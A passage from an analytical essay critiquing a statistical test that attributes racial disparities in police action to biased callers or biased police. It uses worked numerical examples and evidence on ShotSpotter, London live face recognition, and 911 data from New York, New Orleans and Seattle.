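The action rates are the same in both brackets, and only the weights differ. Callers have added 2,000 innocent people to the minority reports. Police usually leave innocent people alone, so this lowers the average action rate for minority people. The majority appears disadvantaged even though innocent minority people face three times the risk of action over the whole chain.

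The size of Δ is also a poor measure of harm. If police never acted against an innocent person, they would take 300 actions in each group, none of them resulting from the callers' bias. But the rates among reported people would be 15 percent for the majority and 7.5 percent for the minority, so Δ would rise from 6 to 7.5 points.

Benchmark tests, which compare decision rates between groups, have long had problems of this kind. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, note that both benchmark tests and outcome tests, which compare how often decisions prove correct, can suggest discrimination where there is none. They prove that, under a common statistical assumption, a conclusion is correct whenever both tests support it. They apply this method to 2.8 million police stops in California and find evidence of widespread racial discrimination.

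In the example, 83 percent of the majority people police acted against were offenders, compared with 62.5 percent of the minority people. An outcome test would therefore suggest that police act against minority people on weaker evidence, while Δ suggests that they are harder on the majority. An analyst who had both results would at least know not to trust Δ alone. But outcome tests need a record of whether each action was justified, such as whether a search found a weapon, and many police actions leave no such record.

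### Zero disparity with biased callers or police

By the theorem, Δ is zero if treatment is fair at both stages, but a Δ of zero does not show that either stage is fair.

Suppose callers over-report innocent minority people as before, and police are also biased, acting against 14 percent of reported innocent minority people instead of 6 percent. Police then take 420 actions against innocent minority people and 300 against minority offenders, a total of 720 for 4,000 reports. That is 18 percent, the same as for the majority, so the added police bias brings Δ to zero and removes the only sign of the over-reporting. Yet police now act against innocent minority people in 5.25 percent of incidents, reported or not, which is seven times the 0.75 percent for innocent majority people.

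Biases within one stage can also cancel. If callers treated the groups alike, half of the reported people in each would be innocent. Police could then act against 10 percent of reported innocent minority people and 26 percent of reported minority offenders, instead of 6 and 30 percent. Both averages are 18 percent, so Δ would not show a bias that harms innocent minority people and benefits minority offenders.

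The test also misses over-reporting that applies equally to offenders and innocent people. Suppose bias makes callers 1.5 times as likely to report a minority person, whether or not that person has offended. They report 75 percent of minority offenders instead of 50 percent, and 18.75 percent of innocent minority people instead of 12.5 percent. The minority reports now include 1,500 offenders and 1,500 innocent people, so the innocent share is still 50 percent. Even-handed police act against 540 of these 3,000 people, again 18 percent, so Δ is zero. But the callers' bias has raised police actions against minority people by half, from 360 to 540.

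This last case also contradicts a remark in an appendix to the preprint. Han and colleagues correctly show there that parity in reporting and independence together make both the innocent shares and the overall reporting rates equal. They add that most pairs of these four conditions imply the other two, including independence and equal innocent shares. Both of those conditions hold in the example, but callers report 50 percent of majority offences and 75 percent of minority ones. The theorem doesn't depend on the remark. However, even an analyst who learned that the innocent shares were equal could not conclude that callers were unbiased.

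### Nonzero disparity without unequal treatment

The theorem also requires race and criminality to be independent within each context. If an analyst measures context too coarsely, this condition can fail, and Δ can differ from zero even when nobody treats anyone differently by race.

In the hypothetical town used earlier, 60 percent of each group's incidents in the north and 20 percent in the south involve an offence. Suppose each group has 10,000 incidents, with 80 percent of minority incidents in the north and 80 percent of majority incidents in the south. Callers everywhere report 50 percent of offences and 12.5 percent of non-offences, and police act against 30 percent of reported offenders and 6 percent of reported innocent people.

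| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | 2,800 | 5,200 |
| Offenders reported | 1,400 | 2,600 |
| Innocent people reported | 900 | 600 |
| Actions | 474 | 816 |
| Action rate, whole town | 20.6% | 25.5% |
| Action rate, north only | 26.6% | 26.6% |
| Action rate, south only | 18.0% | 18.0% |

Δ is zero in both districts but about −5 points for the town as a whole, so an analyst who doesn't know the district would wrongly conclude that someone is treating minority people unfairly.

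Coarse context can also hide real bias. If callers in this town reported 37.5 percent of innocent minority people instead of 12.5 percent, there would be 4,400 minority reports and 888 actions. The action rate for minority people would be 20.2 percent, almost the same as the majority's 20.6 percent, because the distortion from combining the districts would nearly cancel the effect of the callers' bias.

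Very small unrecorded differences can matter in real data. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* examines stops of men aged 17 to 26 in New York from 2003 to 2013, excluding stops where a dispatcher had sent the officer to a particular suspect. It compares stops within the same precinct, season, shift and type of location, among other details, and within the same sector and beat when officers recorded them. Officers used force on minority men 2.3 percentage points more often than on White men.

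The paper then reports how much the chance of meeting a minority man would have to vary between encounters in the same group to make this gap statistically insignificant. If officers did not discriminate in whom they stopped, a factor of about 1.06 in the odds would be enough, which is the difference between a 50 percent chance and one of about 51.5 percent. If they did discriminate, at the rate Knox and colleagues estimated, the factor would be 1.33, or 50 percent against about 57 percent. Census data suggest that such differences are possible, because 77 percent of encounters took place in areas where the racial mix varied enough from block to block.

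These calculations concern whom officers meet, while Han and colleagues' assumption concerns who offends, so the figures cannot be applied directly to Δ. But both analyses depend on incidents within a context being comparable. The New York comparison used much more detail than the precinct alone, although officers left the sector blank in about 34 percent of records and the beat in 80 percent. According to the paper, a loss of statistical significance is not evidence that officers treated people equally.

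### Selecting on reports

Every calculation of Δ uses only reported incidents. The report is a collider, with arrows into it from race, criminality and context, so selecting on it can link race and criminality even when they are independent among all incidents. In the example, a fifth of people in each group are offenders, but offenders make up half of the reported majority people and a quarter of the reported minority people.

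Han and colleagues have a good reply. They use an equal action rate among reported people only to test for parity, not to define fairness, and they do not assume that reported incidents resemble unreported ones. If perceived race has no effect on reporting, the graph has no arrow from race to the report, and selecting reported incidents cannot link race and criminality. The test is therefore meant partly to detect distortion caused by race's effect on reporting.

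This reply works only if context and criminality include everything that affects both the report and the action. Hazlett, McMurry and Shinkre (2025) state in *Post-treatment problems* that, in general, comparing cases selected on something the supposed cause may have affected is safe only if the analyst observes all the common causes of that selection and the outcome. They consider that requirement unrealistic in many settings.

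An example in which offences differ in seriousness shows what can go wrong. Suppose that half of the 2,000 offences in each group are serious. Callers report 80 percent of serious offences and 20 percent of minor ones by people in the majority group, but 50 percent of each kind by people in the minority group. They therefore report 1,000 offenders in each group, so parity in reporting holds for offenders. Police act against 45 percent of reported serious offenders and 15 percent of reported minor ones, regardless of race.

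Officers therefore act against 390 of the 1,000 reported majority offenders and 300 of the 1,000 reported minority offenders. By Han and colleagues' definition, parity in law enforcement fails by 9 percentage points, although officers treated equally serious offences identically. The difference comes from which offences callers reported. An analyst would have to include seriousness in the context to avoid mistaking this difference for unequal treatment by officers.

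Hazlett and colleagues propose a different comparison that does not require observing all the common causes. For police stops, they ask how race affects the risk of force among people whom officers would stop if they perceived them as belonging to a minority. People whom officers don't stop cannot experience force during a stop. So if nobody would be stopped only when perceived as White, the effect in this group equals the total effect of race across all encounters, divided by the share of people who belong to the group.

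The same reasoning applies to reports. In the 10,000-incident example, being perceived as minority raises the chance of action across all incidents by 1.2 points, from 3.6 to 4.8 percent. Callers would report 40 percent of incidents if they perceived the person as minority. If that 40 percent includes every incident they would report if they perceived the person as majority, the effect among that 40 percent is 1.2 ÷ 0.4, or 3 points against minority people. Δ is 6 points in the other direction. The calculation requires the total number of incidents, including unreported ones, and police files don't contain that number.

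### Comparison with the earlier frameworks

Han and colleagues describe the causal frameworks of Knox and colleagues and of Gaebler and colleagues as "subsets" of their own. To compare them, they simplify their graph by assuming that every report leads to a stop, and they put the report where the earlier work has the stop. They say the graphs are then identical except for criminality.

That comparison leaves out an important part of Knox and colleagues' graph, the unrecorded cause of both the stop and the use of force, such as an officer's suspicion or sense of threat. Criminality cannot fully replace this cause, because officers can suspect an innocent man and be more willing to use force on him as a result. Suspicion also doesn't fit into Han and colleagues' context, because race can influence suspicion and their graph has no arrow from race to context.

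Gaebler and colleagues also include elements that Han and colleagues' graph lacks. They use separate variables for race as the arresting officer perceives it and as the prosecutor perceives it, so that one can change without the other. The graph for their simulation also includes the person's behaviour, such as whether the officer saw them taking part in a drug deal. The analyst never observes this variable, which can be associated with race through a hidden common cause. So Gaebler and colleagues had already included something close to criminality, without assuming that it was independent of race.

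Han and colleagues make a stronger claim about subset ignorability, the condition Gaebler and colleagues need to interpret a gap in decisions as an effect of race. They say their work "naturally derives such justification" from the independence of race and criminality. But independence among all incidents is not enough. In the example, race and criminality are exactly independent and police ignore race, so race has no effect on what police do after a report. Δ is still 6 points, because the callers' bias has left a different mix of people in each group's reports.

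Subset ignorability would follow if parity in reporting also held. An analyst can interpret Δ as the effect of race on police decisions if they assume that parity, but not if they are testing for it. Han and colleagues are right that their formula matches Gaebler and colleagues' once the graphs are simplified, but they use it to test whether two kinds of parity can both be true, while Gaebler and colleagues use it to estimate how much race affects a decision.

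The account of Knox and colleagues' effect among stopped people is less convincing. Han and colleagues express this effect by splitting race into two copies, changing one, and comparing the chance of force given a stop. Both sides of that comparison include only people who are stopped, whereas Knox and colleagues' effect also takes account of people whom officers would have let pass if they had been White. In the earlier example of the town with jaywalkers, such people account for the entire 12-point effect.

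Han and colleagues' graph usefully includes the public's decision to report, which the other two teams leave out, and their definitions separate police action against offenders from police action against innocent people. Unlike Knox and colleagues' method, their test needs no outside estimate of how many stops were discriminatory. But it gives much less information, since a nonzero result does not show who is responsible or how large the effect is.

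Any of these frameworks can miss discrimination that happens before the stage it studies. Huang and colleagues raise this objection to effects measured only after a stop. Parity in law enforcement can likewise miss discrimination at the earlier reporting stage, because it takes the report as given.

Both definitions of parity hold the context fixed, including where a department sends its patrols, so starting with the incident does not remove the problem. Gaebler and colleagues argue more generally that no starting point is statistically privileged.

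## Where a disparity comes from: airport checks, AI detection and emergency calls

A nonzero Δ does not show whether callers or police are responsible, or whether the unequal treatment falls on offenders or on innocent people. Han and colleagues try to narrow this down using ξ, the share of reported people who are innocent.

This share determines the weights of the action rates for innocent people (inn) and offenders (off) in each group's average. A gap between the averages should therefore come from how police treat innocent people when nearly everyone reported is innocent, and from how they treat offenders when nearly everyone reported is an offender.

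| Setting | Innocent share | What Δ approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Airport security checks | Close to 1 | inn(maj) − inn(min) |
| Accurate AI detection | Close to 0 | off(maj) − off(min) |
| Emergency calls | In between | No single difference |

### Airport checks, and how close is close enough

Every passenger goes through airport security, so Han and colleagues treat all passengers as reported, and almost all of them are innocent. They conclude that a negative Δ in this setting means officers act more often against innocent minority passengers than against innocent majority ones. In their preprint, they prove this by letting the share of innocent passengers tend to 1. At any fixed share below 1, even a very high one, the conclusion can be wrong.

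Suppose that 98 percent of the majority people who are checked are innocent, and 99 percent of the minority people. Officers act against 1.0 percent of innocent majority people, 1.1 percent of innocent minority people, and 90 percent of offenders in both groups. The action rates are then

majority: 0.98 × 1.0% + 0.02 × 90% = 2.78%

minority: 0.99 × 1.1% + 0.01 × 90% = 1.99%

Δ is about +0.008, so officers appear to be harder on the majority, even though they treat innocent minority people worse. There are few offenders, but officers act against them so often that these cases account for 1.8 of the majority's 2.78 points.

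A real airport is partly protected from this error. If security checks every passenger, nobody selects whom to report, and the graph's independence assumption implies that both groups have the same share of innocent people within each context. But equal shares don't fully prevent the error, because if 98 percent of each group is innocent and officers act against 90 percent of majority offenders but only 80 percent of minority offenders, Δ is still positive, at about +0.001.

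The formula also gives a margin of error. If offenders make up at most 2 percent of the reported people in each group, and police act at least as often against offenders as against innocent people of the same race, Δ can differ from the true gap in the treatment of innocent people by up to 2 percentage points. The two examples fall well inside that margin, so an analyst can't infer the sign of the true gap from the sign of Δ, but could if Δ were −5 points. If only one passenger in 10,000 were an offender, the margin would shrink to a hundredth of a point. The same check works for accurate detection, where the margin is the largest share of innocent people among those reported in any group.

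### Emergency calls

People who call the police are often right and often wrong, so the averages include both offenders and innocent people. A racial disparity can then come from differences in the share of reported people who are innocent, in police action against innocent people, or in police action against offenders. Han and colleagues isolate one of these sources by assuming that the other two are equal across races.

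In the earlier example, police acted against 18 percent of reported majority people and 12 percent of reported minority people, a Δ of +6 points. Each row of the table shows a different pair of assumptions and one set of numbers that would produce exactly those rates.

| Assumed equal for both races | Formula for Δ | What could explain +6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent share; action against offenders | ξ × [inn(maj) − inn(min)] | Police act against 16% of innocent majority people and 4% of innocent minority people |
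| Innocent share; action against innocent people | (1 − ξ) × [off(maj) − off(min)] | Police act against 30% of majority offenders and 18% of minority offenders |
| Action against innocent people; action against offenders | (off − inn) × [ξ(min) − ξ(maj)] | 75% of reported minority people are innocent, compared with 50% of reported majority people |

In the top two rows, the disparity arises because police treat the majority more harshly, while in the bottom row it arises because callers wrong the minority. The records are equally consistent with every row, so the analyst has to choose the explanation that seems most plausible, as Han and colleagues do when they apply the test to real cities.

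The bottom row also has more possible explanations than they suggest. They interpret a positive Δ under these assumptions as over-reporting of minority people. In the example, callers reported innocent minority people three times as often as innocent majority people. But the innocent share among reported minority people would also be 75 percent if callers reported innocent people of both races at the same rate, but reported half of the offences by majority people and only a sixth of those by minority people. The remedy would then be to get more offences reported rather than to discourage mistaken calls.

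Similarly, Han and colleagues describe reporting as unbiased in the top two rows, but the formulas require only equal innocent shares. The callers in an earlier example, who were 50% more likely to report any minority person, meet that condition.

### AI detection as a hypothetical

Han and colleagues imagine "advanced AI-empowered policing" as a case where the innocent share is near zero, with microphones that recognise gunshots and cameras that recognise wanted people. They say in a footnote that they do not mean to advocate such tools, and in the preprint they add that any use should be heavily monitored and regulated.

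Even so, they state as fact that these systems "often accurately identify criminals, especially those who have committed felonies", without giving figures. Elsewhere they say more carefully that a good system would ideally flag incidents with a higher chance of crime. An ideal system fits the scenario by definition, but it takes evidence to show that an existing one does. Both of their examples have been in use long enough for auditors and police forces to have published numbers.

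### How many gunshot alerts police confirm

ShotSpotter is the best-known gunshot detector, and more than 170 American cities and towns have adopted it, according to the National Institute of Justice's *I Studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*. After its software classifies a sound, a company employee listens to the recording, usually for less than a minute, and decides whether to alert the police.

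The most detailed public count comes from the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13 percent) and classed 47 as unfounded (5 percent), for example because they found firecrackers. The other 771 (82 percent) were unconfirmed, meaning officers found no evidence either way. Over the eight months the auditors sampled, the confirmed share ranged from 8 to 20 percent. Vasquez, writing for Brooklyn's public defenders, puts the confirmed share at about 17 percent for all New York alerts since 2015.

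The Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor's *Overview of Municipal Evaluations on Gunshot Detection Systems* (2024) collects results from other cities. The Durham figures below are calculated from its rounded percentages.

| City and period | Alerts | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, June 2023 | 940 | 122 | 13% |
| Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | 50,176 | 4,556 | 9% |
| Durham, North Carolina, 12-month pilot | about 1,040 | about 170 | 16% |

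Chicago and New York confirm alerts by different standards. Chicago's inspector general required evidence of a gun-related crime, while New York accepts shell casings, video, a witness, a victim, an arrest or a 911 call about the same shooting. About 8,300 of the Chicago alerts had no recorded outcome, and excluding them raises the share with evidence of a gun-related crime to 11 percent.

According to the Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025), 16 percent of alerts from ShotSpotter sensors led to a police report and 25 percent were unfounded, compared with 14 and 24 percent of 911 calls about gunfire. The auditors also call 63 percent of alerts "productive", but that total includes every alert that officers closed with the note "no report needed", so it does not measure how often there was gunfire.

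In Durham, police confirmed roughly 9 percent of the incidents that only ShotSpotter sensors reported, 28 percent of those that only callers reported, and 44 percent of those that both reported. Part of the gap between sensors and callers is probably an artefact, because a call means there was a witness, and a witness makes a shooting easier to confirm.

### Unconfirmed and false alerts

An unconfirmed alert may still be correct. SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, makes this point in a reply to Chicago's inspector general that the Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor summarises. Officers may arrive late or have little time to search, the shooter may pick up the casings, and witnesses may leave or refuse to talk. The company also argues that the recording is itself evidence of gunfire. This argument is weaker, because the question is whether the company's software and staff classified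 the recording correctly.

Critics sometimes treat unconfirmed alerts as false. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, the New York City Comptroller says that false positives send officers to backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time. That figure matches the audit's count for June 2023 only if all 771 unconfirmed alerts were false. If they were all real gunfire, 5 percent of that month's alerts were false, so the audit shows only that the share was between 5 and 87 percent.

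New York's police object that some shootings are confirmed only later in an investigation. They may be right, but they don't keep the data that would show how many. Their contract with ShotSpotter doesn't encourage them to find out. The company's score under the contract is the number of alerts it sends divided by the sum of those alerts, the shootings it misses and the shootings it wrongly dismisses, so false alerts raise the score. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, for a score of 78 percent. If it had sent another 105 alerts, all set off by firecrackers, its score would have been 88 percent.

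Pittsburgh's results suggest that gunshot detection belongs with emergency calls, and the evidence does not support putting its innocent share near zero. A more basic problem is that ξ describes people, while an alert gives only a time and a place. Nobody has a recorded race or a value of C until officers arrive and pick someone out. Even when the gunfire is real, someone they stop nearby may have had nothing to do with it.

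In Chicago, 1,056 of the 50,176 alerts (2.1 percent) led directly to a documented investigatory stop. The inspector general found another 1,366 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any of those alerts. In a sample of these reports, many officers cited how often alerts occurred in the area. Past alerts can therefore contribute to a stop even when the microphones detected nothing that day.

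The National Institute of Justice article reports no increase in police enforcement after alerts compared with 911 calls. This is reassuring about individual responses, but sensors also increase the number of responses. In Durham, alerts without a matching 911 call more than doubled the number of gunshot notifications in the pilot area. They added 7 incidents that ended in an arrest, a 32 percent increase, and 71 in which officers collected shell casings or other evidence. Durham's council nevertheless voted in March 2024 not to extend the contract. Chicago dropped ShotSpotter more than two years ago and is now revising its plan to test gunshot detection again, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*.

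### Live face recognition in London

Cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist come closer to the scenario, because an alert does single out a person. London's Metropolitan Police reports on its use of them each year. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the cameras scanned more than three million faces and gave ten false alerts, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force gives the false alert rate as 0.0003 percent.

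That rate uses every scanned face as its denominator, so it is nearly useless for estimating the innocent share. Ten false alerts among three million faces give 0.0003 percent whether the cameras produced twenty alerts in total or twenty thousand. The relevant figure is the share of alerts that were false. South West Londoner reports from deployment records that this share fell from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025. Together with the ten false alerts, the 2025 share implies something like 2,000 alerts in all, though the two figures may not cover quite the same months.

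By this measure the cameras are now very accurate. But the label "AI" is a poor guide to a system's accuracy, since the same police force was using face recognition in 2020, when seven in eight alerts were wrong.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The force calls the sample very small and says that any demographic imbalance is not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share was 30 percent and each false alert was equally likely to fall on anyone, eight or more of the ten would be Black only about once in 630 such years. If the share was half, it would happen about once in 18. The result is therefore surprising unless the scanned crowds were close to half Black, although ten cases are too few to measure the size of a difference.

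This can happen even if the software is no worse at recognising Black faces. A false alert requires a passer-by who resembles someone on the watchlist, so if most people on the list are Black, most of those mistaken for them probably will be too. Checking this would require the racial makeup of the watchlists, which the Metropolitan Police doesn't have. The force's *Freedom of information request reference no*, a 2024 reply to a request for the age, gender and ethnicity of people on ten recent lists, explains that staff delete each list within 24 hours of a deployment. Deletion protects the privacy of those listed, but it also prevents anyone from later comparing the list with the alerts, unless the force first saves a count by ethnicity.

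According to the BBC's headline, none of the false alerts led to an arrest, but police can do much to a person without arresting them. South West Londoner reports that after an earlier false match, officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. In the causal graph, he counts as both reported and stopped.

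### A correct match and an offender

The 0.56 percent figure measures mistaken identity. It would equal the share of people who were innocent only if everyone on the watchlist had committed the offence they were listed for.

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests over the year. According to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*, the courts wanted 549 of these people and the force wanted 347. Some were suspects whose guilt no court had yet decided. The force says it has arrested more than 1,400 people through the technology to date, and that more than 1,000 of them were charged or cautioned. This is fairly strong evidence that the watchlists contain many offenders, but a charge is an allegation, and some of the remaining cases may be unfinished.

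Arrests also leave out many of the people flagged. Big Brother Watch (2025), a group that campaigns against the technology, says the force's own report shows that most people flagged were not wanted for arrest. If so, a correct match often identifies someone police want to find or check for another reason, and it is unclear what C should mean for them. They may have offended years ago and be doing nothing wrong when they pass the camera.

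If a fifth of the people on a list are innocent of what police suspect, and false matches are at 0.56 percent, the innocent share among alerts would be about 20 percent, almost all of it due to the list. The margin of error for interpreting Δ would then also be about 20 percentage points, and better software would hardly reduce it. Live face recognition in London probably has a much lower innocent share than gunshot detection, but the published figures show only that the cameras rarely mistake one person for another.

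### Offenders the system never flags

The test would still have a gap even if the detection system had perfect precision, meaning it never flagged an innocent person. Suppose a city has 1,000 minority offenders and 1,000 majority offenders. The system flags 90 percent of the minority offenders and 30 percent of the majority offenders, and police act against half of everyone flagged.

| | Minority | Majority |
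|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 300 |
| Acted against | 450 | 150 |
| Action rate among those flagged | 50% | 50% |

Δ is zero, although a minority offender is three times as likely as a majority offender to face police action. Han and colleagues' interpretation of the AI scenario is correct here, since police do treat flagged offenders equally, but it doesn't cover the 700 majority offenders whom the system missed. An innocent share of zero means that the system makes no false accusations, but it may still look for one group more than the other.

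The outcome of gunshot detection depends largely on where a city puts its sensors. The New York City Comptroller found that New York began with the Brooklyn and Bronx precincts that had the most confirmed shootings. VerBruggen of the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, concludes in *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* that sensors seem to follow gun violence, although they end up disproportionately in minority areas. Pittsburgh's sensors cover just over a third of the city, and officials expected their main expansion to cover 447 of 664 gun assaults and 99 of 156 gun homicides. That is a sensible use of a limited number of microphones, but someone who fires a gun elsewhere in Pittsburgh comes to police attention only if a person calls or an officer is nearby.

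Sensors can also miss gunfire within the area they cover. In Manhattan, ShotSpotter missed its 90 percent target in 30 of the 41 months to December 2022, and the company blamed noise, dense building and the type of construction in Harlem. In Durham's pilot area, sensors detected 26 of the 52 incidents in which someone was wounded or killed, while callers reported 50. The sensors work only outdoors, but the evaluation attributed eight of the misses to human or system error.

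Sensors may also change whether residents report gunfire. In Pittsburgh, 911 calls about gunfire fell by half after ShotSpotter arrived. If residents now rely on the sensors instead of calling, police are less likely than before to learn of a shooting the sensors miss. The auditors did not establish why calls fell.

Han and colleagues' definitions of parity hold context fixed, so they do not count sensor placement as unequal treatment. In the hypothetical town, four in five shootings by minority people happen in the north, and four in five by majority people happen in the south. If sensors in the north detect 90 percent of shootings and callers in the south report 30 percent, parity in reporting holds because both groups have the same chance of detection within each district. Across the town, however, police learn of 78 percent of shootings by minority people and 42 percent of those by majority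 people. Whether that is unfair depends on why the sensors are in the north, which comparisons within a district cannot show.

Watchlists differ because they select people rather than places. Two people wanted for the same offence can live on the same street, and police may have listed only one of them. If race influenced that choice, parity in reporting fails even within the context, yet Δ can still be zero. Where police park the cameras adds a separate geographic difference. In the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), Garbett, a Green Party member, warns that the technology disproportionately affects Black and brown communities. The force could test that claim by counting the faces scanned in each area and breaking down each watchlist by race.

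### Why a model trained on police records does not fit

The scenario depends on the share of flagged people who are innocent, so using AI is not enough to place a tool in it. A crime forecast for a 500-foot box on a map does not identify anyone, and the officers who patrol the box still choose whom to stop. A risk score identifies a person before any incident, so C does not yet have a value.

High accuracy on the training label doesn't rule out a disparity either. In the example of 10,000 incidents per group, a model that predicted police action with 100 percent accuracy would flag exactly the people police acted against. Of those flagged, 17 percent of the majority people and 37.5 percent of the minority people would be innocent.

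Suppose police treat those flags as new reports in similar incidents, and again act against 30 percent of offenders and 6 percent of innocent people, whatever their race. The action rates are 26 percent for the majority and 21 percent for the minority, so Δ is +5 points. This difference comes from the innocent minority people in the records that the model learned from. An analyst who assumed that an accurate AI system flags only offenders would wrongly conclude that police are too hard on majority offenders.

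## The test applied to New York, New Orleans and Seattle

Han and colleagues applied their test to public 911 call records linked to police stop records in New York and New Orleans. An appendix to their preprint adds Seattle. In each city, they compared White people, whom they code as the majority, with Black people and, separately, with Hispanic people.

| | New York | New Orleans | Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|
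| Years | 2018–2020 | 2014–2020 | 2015–2019 |
| Police areas | 77 precincts | 8 districts | 5 districts |
| Calls | 19,509,773 | 2,160,679 | 722,863 |
| Stops | 34,009 | 349,942 | 29,743 |
| Stops that followed a call | 21,130 | 134,746 | 16,414 |
| Share of calls that led to a stop | 0.11% | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Actions studied | Handcuffing; drawing and pointing a firearm | Verbal warning; citation | Frisk; arrest |
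| Sign of most significant Δs | Negative | Positive | Negative |

### How they built the data

Han and colleagues treat every 911 call as a reported incident (R = 1). If a stop followed the call, M is 1, and the stop file records the person's race and what the officers did. Stops that began without a call count as unreported, so Δ excludes them. These make up 38 percent of stops in New York, 45 percent in Seattle and 61 percent in New Orleans, so the New Orleans result covers only a minority of the stops there.

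The New York analysis ranks force by severity and gives each stop the highest level that officers used. The action variable (Y) is 1 if that level reaches a chosen threshold. If the threshold is handcuffing, for example, Y is 1 for handcuffing and anything more severe. Because New York's file covers pedestrian stops, an arrest that began some other way, such as inside a home, would presumably count as no action.

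Han and colleagues use the police precinct or district as a proxy for context because a precinct is often fairly uniform in social and economic terms and the same officers tend to serve it. They repeated the analysis with census block groups, which have 600 to 3,000 residents, and found qualitatively the same results. This check is weak in New York because each block group has few stops. The city's 8.8 million residents make up at least 2,900 block groups, so each would average at most about seven stops that followed a call in three years. The check is more informative in New Orleans, which has many more recorded stops and far fewer residents.

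For each area they calculate Δ and a 95 percent confidence interval,

Δ ± 1.96 × √[p(maj)(1 − p(maj)) ÷ n(maj) + p(min)(1 − p(min)) ÷ n(min)],

where n is the number of reported people in each group and p is the share of them whom police acted against. If the interval excludes zero, they conclude that at least one of the two parities, in reporting or in law enforcement, has failed in that area.

### What they found

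In New York, most of the statistically significant Δs were negative for both levels of force, meaning that police acted more often against reported Black and Hispanic people than against reported White people. Seattle showed the same pattern for frisks and arrests. Han and colleagues left out Seattle's White–Hispanic comparisons for 2017 and 2019, and for arrests in 2015, because none was significant. In New Orleans, most of the significant Δs were positive.

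Chance is unlikely to explain the disparities. If there were no real differences, about four of New York's 77 precincts would show a significant Δ, and their signs should be mixed. The size of the disparities is less clear, because the published results count areas by the sign of Δ. Only about one in 920 New York calls led to a stop, so even a large relative difference between groups would usually be a small fraction of a percentage point.

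The contrast between cities is also hard to interpret because Han and colleagues studied different actions in each. They found negative results in the two cities where they looked at coercive actions, such as handcuffing, frisks and arrests, and a positive result where they looked at warnings and citations. A verbal warning can even be the lenient outcome for someone who might have received a citation. Running the test on arrests in New Orleans would help to show whether the sign depends on the city or on the action.

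### How they explain the difference

Han and colleagues attribute New York's negative Δs to biased police action against minority people, whether innocent or guilty. The same reasoning would imply that New Orleans police are biased against White people, which Han and colleagues call "not a likely scenario". They instead assume that the police there treat the groups alike, and conclude that callers over-report minority people.

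This conclusion rests on a judgement about police, because the study did not measure callers' behaviour by listening to calls or checking how many were mistaken.

The same judgement affects how Han and colleagues interpret New York. If police there were even-handed, a negative Δ would point to bias against White people in reporting, a possibility they do not pursue. They take a negative Δ to mean that police are biased against minority people, and a positive Δ to mean that callers are. On this reading, minority people are wronged whatever the sign of Δ, so the data help only to decide who is responsible.

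One can reasonably doubt that New Orleans police are hostile to White people, but police could produce a positive Δ in other ways. Fogliato and colleagues suggested that police may put less effort into solving less serious violent crimes when the victim is Black. Where victims and offenders tend to be the same race, this neglect would lower the rate at which police act against Black people reported as offenders.

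Han and colleagues state the New Orleans finding more firmly in the caption to their results, where they "conclude" it, than in the abstract, where they call it the "likely reason". MIT IDSS's *The Police or the Public?*, their university's summary of the three-city study, says only that the pattern is "potentially due to reporting bias".

### The missing race of people police did not stop

The test requires the numbers of White, Black and Hispanic people whom callers reported. The call files do not include these numbers, and officers record race only if they stop someone. Race is therefore missing for 99.9 percent of the New York calls, 98 percent of the Seattle calls and 94 percent of the New Orleans calls.

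Han and colleagues fill the gap by imputation, which means estimating missing values from the data they have. For each type of call in a precinct, they find the types of stop it often leads to. They calculate the racial makeup of the people in those stops, counting only stops that followed a call, and apply it to every call of that type in the precinct. If 70 percent of the people in those stops were Black, for example, they count 700 of 1,000 calls as being about Black people. They then add up the estimates for all call types.

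This assumes that, for a given type of call and precinct, the people officers stopped had the same racial makeup as those they did not stop. Han and colleagues correctly point out that this differs from assuming that race and stops are unrelated across the whole precinct, because some types of call lead to stops more often than others. But they do assume that race and stops are unrelated within each type of call in a precinct.

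### Why a biased stop disappears

Han and colleagues do not work out how the imputation affects their test, and the derivation that follows is not in their paper. Suppose each call type matches exactly one stop type. A type has N calls and S stops, and S(d) of those stops involve people of race d. The imputed number of calls about race d is N × S(d) ÷ S, so the estimated stop rate is

S(d) ÷ [N × S(d) ÷ S] = S ÷ N.

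Race has cancelled out. Within each call type, the estimated stop rate is the same for every group, however differently officers treated them.

A hypothetical precinct shows how this can affect Δ. Callers report 5,000 majority people and 5,000 minority people, 500 in each group for fighting and 4,500 for looking suspicious. Officers stop 50 people from each group over fights, but they stop 30 majority people and 60 minority people on the suspicious-person calls. They cite half of the people they stop.

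| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Actual calls | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Stops over fights | 50 | 50 |
| Stops of suspicious persons | 30 | 60 |
| Citations | 40 | 55 |
| **Actual citation rate per call** | **0.80%** | **1.10%** |
| Imputed calls about fights | 500 | 500 |
| Imputed calls about suspicious persons | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| **Estimated citation rate per call** | **1.14%** | **0.85%** |

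The true Δ is −0.3 points, but the estimated Δ is +0.3. Minority people made up two-thirds of those stopped as suspicious, so the imputation assigns them two-thirds of the suspicious-person calls. These calls rarely lead to a citation, which lowers the estimated minority rate. An analyst who followed Han and colleagues' reasoning for New Orleans would conclude that callers over-report minority people, even though callers treated both groups alike and the only bias was in whom officers stopped.

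Racial differences in the estimates can then come from only two places: the mix of call types, as in this example, and what officers do after a stop. Within one call type, the estimate reduces to

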